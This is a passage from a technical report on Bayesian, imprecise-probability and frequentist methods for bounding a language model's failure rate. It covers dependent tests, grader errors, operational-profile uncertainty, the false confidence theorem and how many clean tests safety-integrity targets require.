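The assessor described earlier, who is 90% sure that q is at most 0.001, had a worst-case confidence of 0.993 that q is at most 0.01 after 300 clean, independent tests. If she gives a 5% probability to positive dependence between tests, that confidence is 0.928. It then falls as clean tests accumulate, to 0.87 after 1,000 and 0.47 after 3,000. A model that fails independently on one task in a thousand would probably have failed at least once in 3,000 tests, so a clean record of that length makes it more likely that the tests could hardly have revealed a failure. Salako and Zhao point out that, in practice, the test tasks may have been unusually easy, or the scoring may have missed the failures.

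Small doubts about independence have a small effect up to a point, after which the bound jumps. In the same example, the worst-case 95% upper bound on q after 300 clean tests was 0.0035. It rises to 0.0042 if φ is 1%, 0.0085 if φ is 3%, and 0.12 if φ is 4%. At 4%, the fully dependent case alone accounts for more than 5% of the posterior probability, and a modest increase in b cannot bring that share below 5%. Salako and Zhao report a similar jump for software that cannot be free of faults. After 100,000 clean tests, their 99% bound is 0.000047 under independence and 0.1 when the assessor gives positive dependence a probability of only 0.35%.

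The decline does not occur if the assessor's 90% belief is that the software never fails. A record without failures is not evidence against that belief, so her worst-case confidence rises towards 0.95. Failures can also prevent the decline, because a failure followed by a success rules out λ = 1. In Salako and Zhao's self-driving example, where the assessor sets a minimum failure rate, confidence can then rise towards certainty, but only after a great many further successes. If she initially thinks positive dependence is at least as likely as the software meeting the target, a few isolated failures instead leave her worst-case confidence permanently at zero.

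Doubts about negative dependence hardly affect the result of a clean test, so an assessor can concentrate on reasons why successes might cluster. Her value for φ has to rest on different evidence, such as a check that the scoring catches planted failures or that the tasks are as hard as those in use. Without such evidence, further clean tests may be useless or even counterproductive.

The Klotz model fits language models only roughly, because it assumes that tests run in order and that each depends only on the one before. Fresh sessions can run at the same time and share a template, a faulty tool or an outdated fact. Salako and Zhao also note that the same λ has to describe both runs of failures and runs of successes, and that the kind of dependence cannot change during the test. For tests with known groups, a limit on c is easier to explain and check. The Klotz analysis is more useful as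 a warning that even a small doubt about independence, with no specific cause in mind, can affect the conclusions.

### A memory experiment that changed the wrong quantity

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues studied how much dependence matters in HIP-LLM, their framework for using a set of priors to jointly estimate a language model's failure rates on related groups of tasks. They asked a model 300 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages, in one continuous session. Each request included the whole conversation so far, which had grown to about 201 kilobytes after 299 questions. They used the size of this history as a proxy for the strength of dependence, assuming the two were proportional.

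Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues then set the BoolQ success rate to 0.915 for the independent case and to 0.940 and 0.945 for two dependent cases, and recalculated the posterior envelopes. The envelopes moved smoothly towards higher reliability. The researchers concluded that dependence mainly shifts the results by a controlled amount without changing their general character.

The experiment does not support this conclusion, because raising the success rate changes q without making the results dependent. Dependence changes how precisely q can be estimated from 300 results, even if the number of successes stays the same. With a success rate of 0.915 in 300 independent tests, the standard error is 0.016 and the 95% interval extends about 0.03 on either side. If each group of ten tests shared one outcome, the standard error would be 0.051 and the interval would extend about 0.10 on either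 side. The envelopes should have widened, but the calculation still treated the results as independent.

A better experiment would ask the model the same questions in fresh sessions and in continuous ones, in several random orders, and measure how often the model fails immediately after a failure. If that rate exceeds the overall failure rate by more than chance would explain, the results depend on one another, and the recalculation would have to use a formula that allows for this. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues sketch such an extension, in which a hidden state of the conversation changes over time and affects the chance of failure.

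### Errors in scoring

The count of failures also depends on the grader, the person or program that marks each result. Suppose the grader flags a share r of all tasks as failures, detects a share d of the real failures, and wrongly flags a share f of the successes. The flags come from both sources, so

r = qd + (1 − q)f

which gives

q = (r − f) / (d − f)

provided that d is larger than f. If r is 0.01, d lies between 0.8 and 1, and f lies between 0 and 0.01, then q can be anywhere from 0 to 0.0125. At the lower end every flag is a false alarm. At the upper end every flag is correct and the grader has missed a fifth of the failures.

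This range leaves out sampling error. Three flags in 300 tasks give an r of 0.01, but the 95% upper bound on r is 0.026. Dividing by 0.8 gives an upper bound of 0.032 on q. If the grader flags nothing in 300 tasks, the upper bounds are 0.0099 on r and 0.0124 on q. False alarms do not matter for the upper bound, since a higher f only lowers the estimate of q.

The assessor has to test the grader separately to find limits for d and f. If the grader flags all of 14 known failures, she has 95% confidence that d is at least 0.8. To show with the same confidence that f is below 0.01, she needs 299 known successes with no false alarms. A good model produces plenty of successes, but a test with three failures in 300 cannot supply the 14 failures. She can collect failures from weaker models or create them deliberately. These may be easier to detect than the model's own failures, which would make the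 lower limit on d too high.

The formula also assumes a fixed definition of failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave scoring noise out of HIP-LLM, but they show the effect of changing the definition. On 257 Python programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% at the first attempt, and 49.4% when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed. This difference comes from the definition, not from measurement error, so a user who runs only the first answer needs the 47.1% figure however good the grader is.

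### When imperfect scoring prevents all learning

Building d and f into the imprecise beta model makes the posterior range allow for the grader's errors. But with a near-ignorance set, which leaves the next outcome completely open before the tests, the tests then do nothing to narrow the range for that outcome. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007) illustrated this in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* with a medical test that sometimes gives a wrong result. The probability that the next patient is ill still ranges from 0 to 1, however rare the errors and however many patients take the test.

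In a 2009 paper, Piatti and colleagues proved a general theorem that applies to any near-ignorance set and any quantity that varies continuously with the unknown rates. Suppose the set leaves the quantity's upper limit completely open before any data are seen. If the observed data have a positive probability at the point where the quantity is largest, and that probability varies continuously nearby, the data do not change the upper limit. The same holds for the lower limit at the point where the quantity is smallest.

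For the imprecise beta model and a grader, the conditions become simple:

- The upper probability that the next task fails drops below 1 only if the assessor has seen at least one mark that a real failure could never receive. A pass counts only if the grader catches every failure, so d must be exactly 1.
- The lower probability rises above 0 only if she has seen at least one mark that a success could never receive. A flag counts only if the grader never raises a false alarm, so f must be exactly 0.

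The extreme priors cause this. If every task were a failure, a grader with d = 0.99 would still pass all 300 with probability 0.01^300, or 10^−600, which is not zero. The near-ignorance set contains priors that put almost all their probability next to q = 1, and however many passes there are, some of these priors are extreme enough to outweigh them. With a perfect grader the probability would be exactly zero, which no prior in the set can outweigh, and the upper mean after 300 passes would be 1/301.

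With a single uniform prior, by contrast, the mean of q after 300 passes is about 0.0033 whether d is 1 or 0.99. Piatti and colleagues conclude that ignoring small observation errors, which is harmless with most single priors, may be unjustified with a set of priors.

They also examine three ways round the problem. First, an assessor can place the near-ignorance set on the flag rate r, within the range from f to d that the errors allow, but the posterior range then stays at f to d. Second, she can ignore those limits, estimate r as if it could take any value from 0 to 1, and convert the answer to q. This can produce impossible values, such as a negative lower estimate of q when f = 0.01 and there are no flags. Third, she can treat the grader as perfect, as most people who apply the model do. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify in theory but admit that it has given useful results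 in practice, and leave the conflict as an open problem.

The theorem is correct, but it relies on implausible priors. With s = 1 and d = 0.99, the prior mean must lie within about 10^−598 of 1 for a failure on the next task to be more likely than not after 300 passes. If an assessor excludes only the priors with a mean above 0.99, the upper mean after 300 passes from a grader with d = 0.9 is about 0.0037. This fits a suggestion by Piatti and colleagues, whose preliminary experiments showed that learning becomes possible again once the set excludes the most extreme priors. They still worry that any particular cut-off is arbitrary. The choice of cut-off makes little difference for a clean test, so their objection weakens the claim to start from ignorance more than it weakens the resulting bound.

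Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem because the assessor's stated belief puts most of the prior probability away from q = 1. If she is initially 90% confident that q is at most 0.001, then after 300 passes her worst-case confidence that q is at most 0.01 is 0.987 with a grader that catches only 80% of failures and 0.993 with a perfect grader.

### A set of operational profiles

Uncertainty about use can take a similar form. Suppose tasks fall into groups with failure rates q_1, q_2 and so on, and that group j makes up a share w_j of the intended use. The overall failure rate is

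q = Σ w_j q_j

where the weights w_j add up to 1. An assessor who doesn't know the weights can state a range for each and find the combinations that give the lowest and highest q. Because q is a weighted sum, the highest value comes from giving the worst group as much weight as its range allows, then the next worst, and so on. For example, three groups might have failure rates of 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05, with weights of 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.4, and 0 to 0.1. The overall rate then lies between 0.0036 and 0.010.

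Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested how sensitive HIP-LLM's results are to such weights. They mixed questions from BoolQ and RACE-H, and weighted RACE-H at 0.10, 0.517 and 0.90. The middle value reflects the sizes of the two datasets. The three envelopes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 overlapped heavily, while those for GPT-4o were clearly separated.

The extremes follow directly from their table of scores. For GPT-4o, they correspond to the failure rates of 13% and 41% in Zhao's example.

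| Model | BoolQ score | RACE-H score | Success rate for RACE-H weights from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.552 | 0.59 to 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.85 to 0.89 |

These ranges overlap between 0.85 and 0.87, but that does not leave the choice between the models open. Both would face the same users, so the assessor should compare them at each weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher at every weight in the set, and GPT-4o would overtake it only if RACE-H questions made up less than about 3% of use. (The GPT-4o score of 0.552 may itself be an error. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models, and their table makes it by far the lowest score on RACE-H, but their description of the posteriors ranks GPT-4o second.)

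HIP-LLM also accepts a probability distribution over the weights, which gives an average over possible patterns of use. This makes sense if the assessor can estimate the distribution from usage records. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no such records and simulated the weights. Without records, a set of weights is more defensible, because a distribution would need a prior of its own. A set also suits a developer who sells one model to many firms, since each firm has its own mix of uses rather than the average one.

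Weights can only rearrange groups that the test covers. If a share u of future tasks belongs to kinds that nobody has tested, their failure rate could be anything up to 1, and the upper bound on q becomes

(1 − u) × (bound for the tested kinds) + u

With u = 0.05, the overall bound can't fall below 0.05, however many tests the model passes. A group with few tests can have a similar effect. If the model passes all three tasks tested from one group, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that group is still 0.63. If that group could make up a tenth of use, it alone adds 0.063 to the bound on q.

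### Combining the limits

All three kinds of error can raise the upper bound, so a cautious estimate uses the worst-case limit for each. The table starts from 300 tasks, none of them flagged, and relaxes the assumptions one after another.

| Assumption relaxed, in addition to those above | 95% upper bound on q |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 |
| Groups of ten share one outcome with probability up to 0.5 | 0.019 |
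| The grader may miss up to 20% of failures | 0.023 |
| Up to 5% of use is of untested kinds | 0.072 |

(The third row assumes that when a linked group fails, the grader either catches all ten failures or misses them all. If it could miss them one by one, the bound would be lower.)

For comparison, increasing s from 1 to 2 raised the bound from 0.0099 to 0.0157. In this example, the choice of prior affects the bound less than dependence does, and far less than untested use does.

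The combined bound keeps its 95% confidence only if the other limits are certain. If the assessor has estimated them too, the chances of error can add up. Three limits that each hold with 95% confidence all hold with at least 85% confidence. To keep 95% overall, she can use 98.3% confidence for each, which raises the starting bound from 0.0099 to 0.0136. Assuming the worst value for every limit may also be more cautious than necessary, since some combinations may be impossible. For example, the template that links a group's outcomes might also make its failures easy to detect.

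A range is too wide to use when its two ends lead to different decisions. If a firm can accept a failure rate of up to 0.05, an upper bound of 0.072 does not justify deployment, although the true rate may be close to zero. Another 3,000 clean tests of the same kind would lower the bound only to 0.052, because 5% of tasks would still be of untested kinds. The firm would do better to block those kinds of task, which lowers the bound to 0.023 without more testing, or to sample and score some of them.

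## Whether a set of priors improves on a single prior

Dependent tests, missed failures and untested kinds of task can each change a bound on the failure rate more than the choice of prior does. Using a set of priors instead of one is therefore worth the extra work only if it corrects something misleading in the single-prior answer.

### The argument from unjustified precision

The case for sets of priors usually runs like this:

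1. A small test, together with whatever else the assessor knows, does not single out one prior.
2. The estimated failure rate depends on which prior she picks.
3. She should not report an estimate more precisely than her evidence supports.
4. She should therefore report the range of estimates from all the priors she cannot rule out.

Test results favour some priors over others, so the claim that the evidence does not single out a prior needs some care. The probability of no failures in 300 tasks is 0.033 under Jeffreys' prior and 0.0033 under the uniform prior. An assessor who judged priors by how well they predicted this result would prefer Jeffreys' prior by ten to one. By that standard, the best prior puts all its probability on a failure rate of zero, but hardly anyone would adopt it for that reason. Evidence from earlier versions of the model can narrow the choice, but few assessors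 have enough of it to determine a whole distribution.

Estimates can depend heavily on the prior. In the example of four redundant components, where none of 36 failure events involved all four, Troffaes and colleagues use three standard priors to estimate the share of events that involve all four. The estimate is 0.001 with a prior built around the analyst's expectations, 0.013 with Jeffreys' prior and 0.025 with the uniform prior. (They print 0.0125 for Jeffreys' prior because of a small error in the denominator.) They call this variation "somewhat alarming".

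The premise about precision is the weakest of the three. Someone who reports a failure rate of 0.0033 "under a uniform prior" is claiming only that the rate follows from that prior, which is correct. Gelman (2015), himself a Bayesian, accepts that such statements are valid given the assumed prior, but says they typically make no sense as unconditional statements. He objects to priors meant to contain no information, because he thinks their posteriors "tend to be too strong". That is as much a reason to look for a better single prior as it is to use a set of priors.

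So the argument shows that an assessor should tell readers how much her answer depends on the prior. For one failure rate, a table with three priors might be enough. A set shows this dependence more thoroughly, since nobody can suspect her of picking three priors that happen to agree. But if the set is too wide, it can hide things she does know.

### When the choice of prior matters

Suppose one assessor uses the upper mean from the imprecise beta model with s = 2, and another uses the mean from Jeffreys' prior. After k failures in n tasks, the ratio of their estimates is

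(k + 2)/(k + ½) × (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The second factor is close to 1 for any test of reasonable size, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the number of failures.

| Test result | Upper mean, s = 2 | Mean, Jeffreys' prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 30 | 0.0625 | 0.0161 | 3.9 |
| 0 failures in 300 | 0.0066 | 0.0017 | 4.0 |
| 0 failures in 30,000 | 0.000067 | 0.000017 | 4.0 |
| 1 failure in 300 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 | 2.0 |
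| 10 failures in 300 | 0.0397 | 0.0349 | 1.1 |
| 300 failures in 30,000 | 0.01007 | 0.01002 | 1.005 |

Additional tests that the model passes lower both estimates but do not reduce the ratio between them. The estimates come within 10% of each other after about 15 failures, which takes about 15,000 tests if the model fails on one task in a thousand.

Whether a fourfold ratio matters depends on how much the firm will use the model. After 30,000 clean tests, the two assessors expect 0.007 and 0.002 failures in the next 100 tasks, a difference few firms would care about. If the firm tested 30,000 tasks because it plans to run another 30,000, the assessors expect about 2 and 0.5 failures in that run. After a clean test of 30 tasks, they would disagree by nearly as much about the next 30.

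### A distribution over priors

A Bayesian can accept that the evidence leaves several priors open and still refuse to report a range. An assessor who is unsure which prior to use can give each one a probability. This distribution over priors is called a hyperprior, and averaging the priors with its weights produces a single prior again:

π(q) = h₁π₁(q) + h₂π₂(q) + …

where the weights h₁, h₂ and so on add up to 1. For example, she might give the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior a weight of one half each. After 300 clean tasks, Bayes' rule raises the weight of Jeffreys' prior to 0.91, because it predicted the result better. The probability that the next 300 tasks are also clean is then 0.69, between the 0.50 and 0.71 that the two priors give separately.

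With a hyperprior, the priors that better predicted the test results get more weight afterwards, whereas Walley's model still counts a prior that made the results very improbable as much as one that predicted them well. The hyperprior also gives a single probability, which the firm can use directly to weigh costs and benefits.

The hyperprior needs justifying too. In the imprecise beta model with s = 1, each prior is identified by its mean, t. An assessor who treats all values of t as equally likely gets a mean failure rate of 0.00048 after 300 clean tasks. If she instead gives t a density of 2t, which favours larger values, she gets 0.00089, nearly twice as much. The uniform distribution favours no value of t, yet its estimate is less than a third of the 0.0017 from Jeffreys' prior, because a clean test shifts most of the weight to priors with means near zero. If she put another distribution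 over the possible hyperpriors, she would have to justify that one as well.

A single prior is sometimes justified. For example, a developer with long records from fifty comparable releases could estimate how failure rates vary between them and use that as the prior. With a single release and one clean test, the hyperprior is a guess about how to weight priors that are themselves guesses, and the single number it produces does not show this.

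The firm can still make a decision when it has only a range. Salako and Muhammad point out that conservative assessment is a special case of an established decision rule, which picks the action whose worst expected outcome over the set of priors is best. The value of accepting the model is the probability of a clean run, (1 − q)^m, and the value of rejecting it is the smallest probability the firm would tolerate. The rule therefore accepts the model only if the lower probability of a clean run is at least that threshold, which a Bayesian may find too cautious.

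### How arbitrary the edges are

Another objection is that the edges of the set, which depend on the choice of s, are as arbitrary as a single prior. If the assessor cannot justify one prior, it is hard to see how she can justify including every beta prior with s = 2 and none with s = 3.

Defenders of Walley's approach can answer that a reader whose own prior is in the set knows her answer lies within the reported range, while a single posterior is right only for readers who share its prior. Readers whose priors are outside the set have no such assurance, so this reply works only if the set includes most reasonable priors.

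Robust Bayesians, among them James Berger in the 1990s, studied sets with edges that are easier to interpret. The assessor starts with the prior she finds most reasonable, π₀, and admits a probability ε that it is wrong in some way she cannot describe. Her set contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε)π₀ + εQ

where Q can be any distribution at all. With ε = 0 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with ε = 1 it is complete ignorance. Suppose π₀ is Jeffreys' prior and she wants to claim that q is at most 0.01. After 300 clean tasks, Jeffreys' prior alone gives the claim a probability of 0.986. The lower probability is 0.971 if ε is 0.01 and 0.845 if ε is 0.1. She still has to choose ε, but she can at least discuss with a colleague how likely it is that her prior is badly wrong.

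A sharper criticism is that the near-ignorance set is barely needed when the assessor uses only its cautious end. In the imprecise beta model, a larger t makes higher failure rates more probable, whatever the test results. The same extreme prior therefore gives the cautious answer to every claim that q is low, and the assessor could have started with that prior alone. With s = 1, the uniform prior would also do, because it gives almost the same bounds and forecasts after a test with no failures. For a single failure rate, the set with s = 1 therefore justifies the number better than a single prior does, but hardly changes it.

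The criticism does not apply to conservative Bayesian inference, because there the worst prior depends on the claim, so no single prior can replace the set.

### Robustness and coverage

An answer is robust if it holds under every prior in the set, given the results the assessor saw. Coverage is how often answers produced by the same method would be correct in repeated tests. A simple calculation shows that a more robust answer does not necessarily have better coverage.

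With 300 tasks and s = 2, the posterior means range from k/302 to (k + 2)/302. If the true rate is 0.01, this range contains it only when the model fails two or three times, which happens in 45% of tests. If the true rate is 0.1, the range contains it in 15% of tests. Reporting the range therefore does not make the estimate better calibrated. The posterior envelope with s = 1 has at least 95% coverage, but only because it is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs no prior.

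All the priors in a set can also be wrong in the same direction. Suppose they all have means of at most 0.01 and the weight of 200 tasks, but the model really fails 3% of the time. A typical test of 100 tasks has three failures and gives posterior means between 0.010 and 0.017. This range is narrow, but all of it is well below the true rate of 0.03.

Wider bounds are not necessarily better calibrated. An interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true rate but gives no information about it. A 95% interval that contains the true rate 99% of the time is safer than one that contains it 90% of the time, but using it means rejecting more good models.

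### The false confidence theorem

Some statisticians think the case for imprecision is much stronger than this. In his lectures *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models*, Martin (2026) says, "Imprecision isn't an option: it's an obligation". His main evidence is a theorem from *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017).

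When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, navigators estimate their positions from noisy tracking data and calculate the posterior probability of a collision. As the data get worse, the posterior spreads over a larger region, but the part of that region that would mean a collision stays the same size, so the probability of a collision eventually falls. If the uncertainty in the distance is ten times the satellites' combined size, the calculated probability of a miss is always at least 99.5%, even when they are heading straight for each other. A NASA team treated computed collision probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. That threshold would detect 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined size, 65% when it is 20 times, and none when it is above about 34 times.

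The theorem generalises this to any true value of the unknown quantity and any two probabilities below 1, say 95% and 99%. If the posterior density is bounded, there is a false claim that gets at least 95% posterior probability in at least 99% of repeated data sets. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the posterior almost never puts more than 5% of its probability there. The claim that the true value lies outside this region is false, but it almost always gets at least 95% probability.

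If a language model's true failure rate q is 0.01, the claim that q lies outside the interval from 0.0099 to 0.0101 is false. Yet with a uniform prior, its posterior probability is at least 98.5% after any possible result from 300 tasks.

Nobody would base a decision on that claim, and the theorem's supporters acknowledge the problem. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) grants that the existence of such claims "may not be a serious concern" on its own. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, calls their existence in a certain sense "obvious" and asks which claims are affected. For normally distributed data with a flat prior, he proves that claims that the truth lies outside a convex region, such as a disc, are affected if the truth is on the region's edge. In one example, a point on a plane is at distance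 1 from the origin, but the posterior always gives more than 60% probability to the false claim that it is further away. Linear claims, such as "this mean is below 3", are not affected. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, likewise found that the extreme cases tend to involve nonlinear functions of several unknown quantities.

A claim that q is below some limit is one-sided and concerns a single quantity, so the theorem gives little reason to distrust it. (Jeffreys' prior can still be overconfident after a clean test, as its upper bound of 0.0064 showed, but the uniform prior hardly is.)

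Bayesians can also object that the theorem concerns repeated data with the truth held fixed, whereas a posterior is calibrated on average over the prior. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media*, a 2023 paper critical of default priors, accepts that false confidence does not arise when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. On this view, the satellite calculation fails because its flat prior gives huge distances far more probability than small ones.

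Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, offer a frequentist remedy. They construct a distribution for the distance directly, so that its one-sided statements have the correct coverage. In simulations of satellites that barely collide, it gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time, while the Bayesian calculation became more confident in a miss as the noise increased. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that the problem remains for other claims. When the true distance is 2, the method tends to give high confidence to the false claim that it lies outside the range from 1.5 to 2.5. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the theorem does not apply here, because the distribution puts positive probability on a single point and so has no bounded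 density.

None of this shows that a set of priors solves the problem. Balch and colleagues prove that avoiding false confidence for every claim requires giving up ordinary probabilities, but add that this is not enough. In the imprecise beta model with s = 1, every posterior still gives at least 98.5% probability to q lying outside the interval from 0.0099 to 0.0101. Martin and colleagues cite a similar result for another imprecise model of success-or-failure data.

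They want a stricter standard, under which a false claim may receive 95% support in at most 5% of repeated tests. To meet it, they give each possible value of q a plausibility, similar to a p-value. The support for a claim is then one minus the highest plausibility of any value that would make the claim false. If a model fails 3 of 300 tasks, q = 0.01 fits the results perfectly and has a plausibility of 1, so the claim that q lies outside the narrow interval gets no support. This is an imprecise probability method, but it does not use a set of priors.

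### A workflow with many steps

False confidence can affect an important claim when an assessor combines many failure rates. Suppose an agent must complete 100 different steps in a row, each with a true failure rate of 0.001, and failures are independent. The agent then completes the workflow about 90% of the time. A firm tests each step 30 times, for 3,000 tests in total, and sees three failures, each in a different step.

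With a separate uniform prior for each step, the estimated probability of completing the workflow is 0.04, and the posterior assigns more than 99.99% probability to the false claim that the agent fails more than half the time. Each uniform prior adds only one imaginary failure to its step, but together they add 100 to the three real ones.

A separate imprecise beta model for each step, with s = 1, gives a range of 0.03 to 0.91. This avoids the false confidence, but the range is too wide to be very informative. If the assessor instead assumes all the steps have the same failure rate and puts one uniform prior on it, she gets 0.88, which is close to the truth. A better single prior is more useful here than a set, provided the steps are alike. If she doubts that they are, she can see from the range how much the result depends on the assumption.

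### A comparison on real test results

Earlier coverage studies compared frequentist and single-prior intervals. Researchers could test whether sets of priors do better in practice by drawing many small samples from a large pool of scored tasks and checking each method's answer against the pool's failure rate. They would have to compare decisions as well as coverage. The table shows why, using the example of a firm that tests 600 independent tasks and accepts a model if the 95% upper bound on q is at most 0.01.

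| Method | Most failures allowed | Accepted if q is just above 0.01 | Accepted if q = 0.003 | Accepted if q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys' prior | 2 | 6.1% | 73% | 98% |
| Uniform prior, or set with s = 1 | 1 | 1.7% | 46% | 88% |
| Set with s = 2 | 0 | 0.2% | 16% | 55% |

The set with s = 2 gives the fewest wrong acceptances, but it also rejects nearly half the models that fail only once in a thousand tasks. A uniform prior with a 99% bound instead of a 95% one would give exactly the same decisions. A fair comparison therefore requires adjusting the methods until they wrongly accept equally many bad models, then counting how many good ones each accepts.

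For independent tasks, the binomial formula already gives these results, so an experiment would add nothing. An experiment becomes worthwhile when tasks come in groups and the priors come from real evidence. Researchers could run several language models on 50,000 tasks that a program can score reliably, such as coding problems with thorough tests. For each method, they would fix the prior or set of priors in advance, using only results from older models. They would then draw 10,000 samples of 300 tasks from each model's results, selecting individual tasks for some samples and whole groups of tasks built from the same template for others.

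The methods should include Clopper–Pearson bounds, the uniform and Jeffreys' priors, a hierarchical model such as HiBayES, the imprecise beta model, conservative Bayesian inference and HIP-LLM. For each language model, the researchers would record how often the bounds hold, how wide they are, and how many wrong acceptances and wrong rejections they cause. With 10,000 samples, they could measure a 5% error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. They should not average the results over language models, because good coverage for weak models can hide poor coverage for strong ones. They would also have to check the scoring by hand for the strongest models. A failure rate of 0.0005 means only 25 failures in the whole pool, so a few scoring errors would noticeably change the rate treated as true.

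A set of priors would be better than a single prior for making decisions if it accepted more good models at the same rate of wrong acceptances. If a single prior with a stricter bound did equally well, the set's only advantage would be showing readers how much the answer depends on the prior. Sets seem most likely to help when there are many small groups with few failures, because the results then contain little information about how alike the groups are, and the rest has to come from a single hierarchical prior if no set is used.

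## What the bounds can support in safety-critical assessment

An assessor who has a range of probabilities instead of a single one still has to say whether the firm may use the model. Suppose the firm requires a 95% probability that the failure rate, q, is at most 0.01. It can accept the model if every prior in the set gives at least 95%, and reject it if none does. If only some do, the firm can run more tests or restrict the model's use.

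### Accept, reject or test more

The table uses the imprecise beta model to apply this rule to 300 tasks. Each cell gives the lower and upper probabilities that q is at most 0.01.

| Failures in 300 tasks | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 to 1: accept | 0.80 to 1: undecided |
| 1 | 0.80 to 0.951: undecided | 0.58 to 0.951: undecided |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.80: reject | 0.36 to 0.80: reject |

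With s = 1, only one failure count is undecided, however large the test, because the cautious end of the set after k failures is the same posterior as the favourable end after k + 1. With s = 2, at most two counts are undecided. A rejection means that the results miss the firm's standard under every prior in the set. This can also happen to a good model, since one with q = 0.001 fails two or more of 300 tasks about 4% of the time.

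Conservative assessment chooses the action with the best worst case over a set of priors, Γ. Decision theorists call this rule Γ-maximin. Salako and Muhammad use its conditional form, in which the assessor updates the priors before comparing the actions. The rule doesn't allow an undecided outcome, so it rejects the model when the bounds are inconclusive as well as when they are unfavorable.

The stakes determine whether an undecided case is worth resolving. Suppose each task earns the firm $1, each failure costs it $200, and it plans to run 10,000 tasks. After one failure in 300 tests, the set with s = 1 gives a mean failure rate between 1/301 and 2/301, so the expected result of deployment lies between a gain of about $3,400 and a loss of about $3,300. Γ-maximin rejects the model. If an expert charges $20 to score a task, another 300 tests would cost $6,000, more than the firm can expect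 to gain or lose by deciding now. If a failure could cost $2 million, that $6,000 would be small compared with the possible loss.

Testing until the results are good enough makes bad models more likely to be accepted. An assessor might accept a model after 300 tasks without a failure but, if exactly one task fails, run 173 more and accept the model if none of those fail. Every acceptance meets the 95% requirement with s = 1, since one failure in 473 tasks barely meets it. Yet a model with q just above 0.01 has a 7.5% chance of acceptance, compared with 4.9% on the first test alone. A plan fixed in advance to run all 473 tasks and allow one failure keeps the chance below 5%.

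A firm that repairs the fault behind a failure may want to start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more conservative to keep the old results, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many tests this approach requires for the probability that the next 46 tasks all succeed to reach about 0.99. With a uniform prior, the total rises from 4,602 tests with no failures to 9,229 with one failure and 13,855 with two. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of q, the totals for zero, one and two failures are 46,861, 52,320 and 75,760.

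Restricting use often costs the firm less than testing. If the firm releases the model in batches and needs a lower probability of at least 0.95 that the next batch is free of failures, 300 clean tests allow a batch of up to 15 tasks with s = 1. The firm could also limit the model to tasks where a person approves each answer, so that an error by the model alone does no harm.

### Numerical targets

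Safety standards for conventional equipment often state targets as numbers. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, each level sets a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. The last column gives the number of failure-free tests needed to bring the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound to or below the top of that range.

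| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

These bands apply to systems that face no more than one demand a year. At a failure rate of 0.0001, such a system fails about once in 10,000 years, while a language model that handles 10,000 tasks a day fails about once a day. For frequent or continuous use, the standard sets limits per hour instead, and its strictest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To meet that level, the language model would need a q below about 2.4 × 10^−11.

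The bands predate today's language models, so a firm that uses one has to argue that it suits the application. Developers have also set their own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models at its "High" capability level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. An assessor cannot compare a bound on q with that phrase until someone turns the phrase into a number. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it plans to work with developers on practices that could inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

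### How many clean tests a target requires

Suppose a firm adopts the upper limit of the strictest band, 0.0001, and wants 95% confidence that q is no higher. It may instead want a 0.95 probability that the model completes its next 1,000 tasks without a failure. The table shows how many failure-free tests each claim requires.

| Method | q at most 0.0001, with 95% confidence | 1,000 failure-free tasks, with probability 0.95 |
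|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys' prior | 19,200 | 9,300 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 30,000 | gives no probability |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 1 | 30,000 | 19,000 |
| Imprecise beta model, s = 2 | 47,400 | 38,500 |
| Conservative inference, 90% belief that q is at most 0.00001 | 8,300 | 500 |

If an expert needs five minutes to score a task, scoring 30,000 tests takes 2,500 hours. A single failure raises the Clopper–Pearson requirement to about 47,400 tests. Testing on this scale is realistic only for tasks that a program can both generate and score.

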